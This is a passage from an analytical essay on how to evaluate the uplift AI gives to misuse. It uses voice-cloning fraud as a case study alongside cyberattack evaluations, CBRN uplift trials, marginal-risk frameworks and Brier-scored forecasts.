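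*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed published method for finding bottlenecks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing. They used incident records and expert estimates to identify the stages that require the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers. Their tests are meant to show how far AI reduces those requirements. They compare this to measuring inflation, since evaluators would track how difficult a "basket" of common attacks is to carry out as AI improves.

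Applying the method to voice fraud would have led people to ask early on how much of the total work voice cloning saves. Suppose a fraud takes 100 hours, with 5 spent on imitating the voice, 60 on finding and talking to victims, and 35 on moving the money. Software that saves 90% of the work of imitation reduces the total to 95.5 hours. Software that saves 90% of the work with victims reduces it to 46, so the same gang could attempt more than twice as many frauds. A test of either task alone would show the same 90% saving.

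Measuring cost also identifies systems that are no better than a person but much cheaper. However, the tests that Rodriguez and colleagues ran did not measure whether a person believes a message or a caller. The researchers mention sophisticated social engineering as a traditional barrier for attackers, but the three types of challenge they describe involve exploiting software flaws, evading detection and moving through simulated networks.

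### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a framework for assessing the misuse of open AI models, which anyone can download and run. It centres on marginal risk, the extra risk compared with closed models or older technology. An assessor identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of marginal risk, judges how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

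They used the framework to rate seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 warning about voice cloning fully covered the first and last of the framework's six steps but only partly covered the other four. It mentioned safeguards at companies such as Lyrebird but did little to analyse whether they worked, and it gave little indication of how much harm voice scams were doing. The rating measures how complete the argument was, not whether the warning was right. But the gaps mattered, because scam call centres were already taking millions of dollars without visibly relying on clones, and banks could stop payments however convincing the voice was.

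An older tool doesn't always make the marginal risk of a new one small. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors give the example of sexual images of people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, yet people used open image models to produce vast numbers of them within about two years. The new tools were much easier for non-experts to use, and someone making an image, unlike a fraudster, doesn't have to persuade a victim or get money past a bank. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many people could use the older method and what the crime requires beyond the new tool.

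Measured uplift also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological misuse uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If five successive models each raise a wrongdoer's success rate by 20% over the previous one, the final rate is about 2.5 times the original. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one would miss this cumulative increase.

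### What a listening test would have predicted

If an evaluator at the end of 2022 had been given the cloning tools of 2024 and had tested only whether they fooled listeners, the results might have resembled those of Barrington and colleagues. Their median listener accepted clones as the same speaker about 7.5 times as often as voices that were similar by chance. British banks recorded £13.4 million in losses to chief-executive fraud in 2022. Multiplying that by 7.5 gives a forecast of about £100 million a year once cloning became common, about 18 times the actual 2025 figure of £5.6 million.

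The same method fails for the United States. If American losses split the way British losses did, executive impersonation cost about $550 million there in 2023, and the forecast would be $4.1 billion, more than Americans reported losing to all business email compromise in 2025.

A sensible evaluator would have chosen a lower number, if only because some fraudsters would never use a clone. The listening test could not show how much lower, so the evaluator would have needed to investigate several other things.

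Chance soundalikes are a poor stand-in for criminals who impersonate people for a living. Heiding and colleagues tested family calls with cloned and human voices, and the ratio between them was about 1.5. Using that ratio reduces the British forecast to about £20 million, still more than three times too high. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two calls had different scripts. An evaluator in 2022 could have got a better estimate by hiring actors to read the same script over the same poor phone line. Evaluators should give the comparison group the best tools and helpers that a real wrongdoer could get, and report how many wrongdoers could get them.

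The evaluator should estimate the success rate, cost and capacity of every step, then ask what would limit the crime if the tested step became effortless. For family-emergency fraud in 2022, the limit would probably have been couriers and places to send the money. Evidence of this was already public, since police had broken up a Montreal network with American collectors in 2021. Where a full rehearsal would be unsafe or unethical, court records from such cases can show which steps criminals struggle with.

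**The number and skill of attackers.** Uplift can be small for experts and very large for beginners. Suppose 100 experienced gangs and 1,000 beginners each make 1,000 attempts a year, and a new tool changes their success rates as follows.

| Attackers | Success rate before | Success rate after | Successes before | Successes after | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experienced gangs | 2% | 2.5% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1.25 |
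| 1,000 beginners | 0.01% | 0.5% | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Together | 0.19% | 0.68% | 2,100 | 7,500 | 3.6 |

Testing either group alone would give a badly wrong forecast of the total. The beginners might also never succeed, because someone new to crime may have nowhere to send stolen money. Evaluators should test at least two levels of skill and state how many people at each level are likely to try.

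An evaluator should make one forecast with defences unchanged and another with the responses that seem likely from defenders. In 2022 there was already some evidence that banks might offset better voice cloning, because British losses to callers posing as police or bank staff had been falling since 2021. If losses would have been £20 million with defences unchanged, and banks prevented 60% of that, losses would be £8 million. Publishing both figures shows readers how much a reassuring forecast depends on the banks' response. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest something similar for cyberattacks, rating each defence by the cost it adds for an attacker using AI.

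Evaluators need to forecast the number of very large losses separately, because a tool can help a few skilled groups rob much richer victims without changing typical crimes. The average British chief-executive fraud cost £31,000 in 2022 and £28,400 in 2025. A forecast of no change in the average would have been nearly right, but it would have given no warning of the Arup fraud, which took about £20 million, more than British banks recorded for the whole category in 2022.

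### Writing the forecast down

A test of capability uplift is of little use if the evaluator can reinterpret the result later. The forecast "Voice cloning could significantly increase fraud" fits almost any outcome, including the one that occurred. A useful forecast specifies a data source, an amount, a deadline and a probability. If criminals might adopt the tool slowly, the evaluator should give a separate probability for each year.

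Evaluators can then score it. One common method, the Brier score, takes the probability given to an event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The probabilities below are invented, but the outcomes are real.

| Forecast written in December 2022 | Probability given | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
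| British losses to chief-executive fraud in 2025 will be at least double those of 2022 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| By the end of 2025, a company will lose over $20 million to a fraud using a synthetic voice or video | 20% | Yes, Arup | 0.64 |
| By the end of 2023, a published test will show a clone passing a bank's voice check | 60% | Yes, Lloyds | 0.16 |

The average score is 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster, but this one expected too much ordinary fraud and too few enormous losses. The forecaster could correct for that when assessing the next tool.

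### The biological trials

Evaluations of biological misuse have a similar gap between testing one ability and completing a task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compares earlier studies that used human participants. These are the main ones with a comparison or a measured result.

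| Study | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | AI and web against web alone | No significant uplift (p = 0.64) |
| Anthropic trial, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people, 5 with AI | Laboratory | Trend favouring AI, but too few people |
| Trial of two Claude models | Not listed | Controlled trial and expert testing | Uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4 |
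| Novice study, 2026 | 57 people | Computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy with AI |
| Novice trial, 2026 | 153 people | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main measure; modest benefit on intermediate ones |

The p-value of 0.64 means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

The two 2026 studies are the most useful to compare. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is the source of the 4.16 figure. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 4.16 implies that people without AI were right at most about 24% of the time, which left plenty of room for AI to help.

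*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind, tested novices in a real laboratory, where they also needed practical skills that written instructions rarely convey. It found no significant uplift on its main measure. Computer tasks can show that AI supplies missing knowledge, but a novice still has to carry out the laboratory work. Similarly, voice clones fool listeners, but fraud losses have barely changed.

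That comparison is limited because the two studies used different people and tasks. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the AI didn't help. If 5% of people could finish a hard laboratory task without AI and 10% could with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect that doubling only about one time in five. The modest benefit on intermediate measures makes a real but smaller effect plausible.

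Another problem is that the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. Anthropic (2026) described this problem as part of a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

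Even larger trials would have limits. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit, and that some threats involve groups or institutions, while a trial of separate individuals can't show what a team would do. In the executive-impersonation case charged in 2026, for example, prosecutors describe a caller and specialist launderers working together. A trial that gave cloning software to random adults would have revealed little about that group.

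### Cyber misuse

In cybersecurity, one weak test result went out of date very quickly. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. They concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and at larger scale.

About 18 months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, which is above High. OpenAI had treated an earlier model as High since February. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a test built from 20 recent flaws in browser software, it found and used two that nobody had reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models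 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, but OpenAI judged Astra by the two Critical conditions it had published in 2025.

This is strong evidence that AI can now do work that used to require scarce experts. It differs from evidence from an uplift trial because the model did the work itself. There is less published evidence on what AI adds for beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) found that AI agents gave a novice structure and guidance in hacking exercises and made it easier to get started. It was a small case study, so it shows how AI might help beginners but not how much.

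Voice cloning is a poor guide to general-purpose AI systems in one respect, because a cloning tool improves a single step and leaves the next bottleneck in place, while a general-purpose system might help with several steps at once. If such a system raised the success rate of one step by half, overall success would also rise by half. If it did the same for five steps, overall success would rise to 7.6 times its original level, but a test of any single step would still show only a 1.5-fold increase. Evaluators of general-purpose systems therefore have even more reason to test whole chains of steps.

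### Where fraud could mislead

The main objection to learning from fraud is that society can recover from misjudging it. Thousands of criminals commit small thefts, so banks can see the pattern and tighten their checks before the next year's losses. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which are too harmful for anyone to rely on learning from the first few.

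A few years without a rare event are also weak evidence that its risk hasn't risen. Suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe was 2% a year and AI tripled it to 6%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would fall only from 94% to 83%. Seeing three such years would therefore raise the odds that the risk was 2% rather than 6% by only about 13%. By contrast, British banks recorded 432 chief-executive frauds in 2022, and they would almost certainly have noticed if that number had tripled to about 1,300.

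Low observed misuse therefore doesn't establish that risk is low. A 0.1% annual chance of an event that kills a million people means an expected 1,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without such an event. Misuse can also stay low because safeguards work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the general release on 3 September. If no wave of attacks follows, we still can't conclude that the model was harmless or that OpenAI could have released it safely without those protections.

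The availability of human substitutes may also differ. Many people can cry on the phone and pretend to be someone's grandson. If Anthropic is right that only a few hundred specialists can fill the missing role in a new weapons programme, most groups have no human substitute to hire. The last-bottleneck claim would then be more plausible for weapons than for voice fraud.

These differences change how much evidence a developer should wait for, but the developer still has to find the step that limits the crime. If expertise is the main barrier to new biological weapons, an AI that gives expert advice could be very dangerous. If teams with expert advice still fail in the laboratory or can't obtain materials, better advice will matter less, and governments should guard the laboratory equipment and materials at least as closely as the AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors criticised one biosecurity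 study for leaving out this kind of defence, including controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA.

It also makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive when a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 while still unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold, and later judged the burden reasonable. A similar precaution against voice cloning would have been harder to justify on the fraud losses alone, but a modest one, such as requiring customers to prove they had the speaker's consent, would have been a small burden.

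Evaluators can still check some of their forecasts about biological misuse without waiting for an attack. They can predict how many novices will complete the next laboratory trial, whether suppliers will refuse a suspicious test order, or how long a team with AI will take to solve a harmless problem that requires the same skills. If those predictions keep failing, the same evaluators' estimate of a catastrophe deserves little trust.
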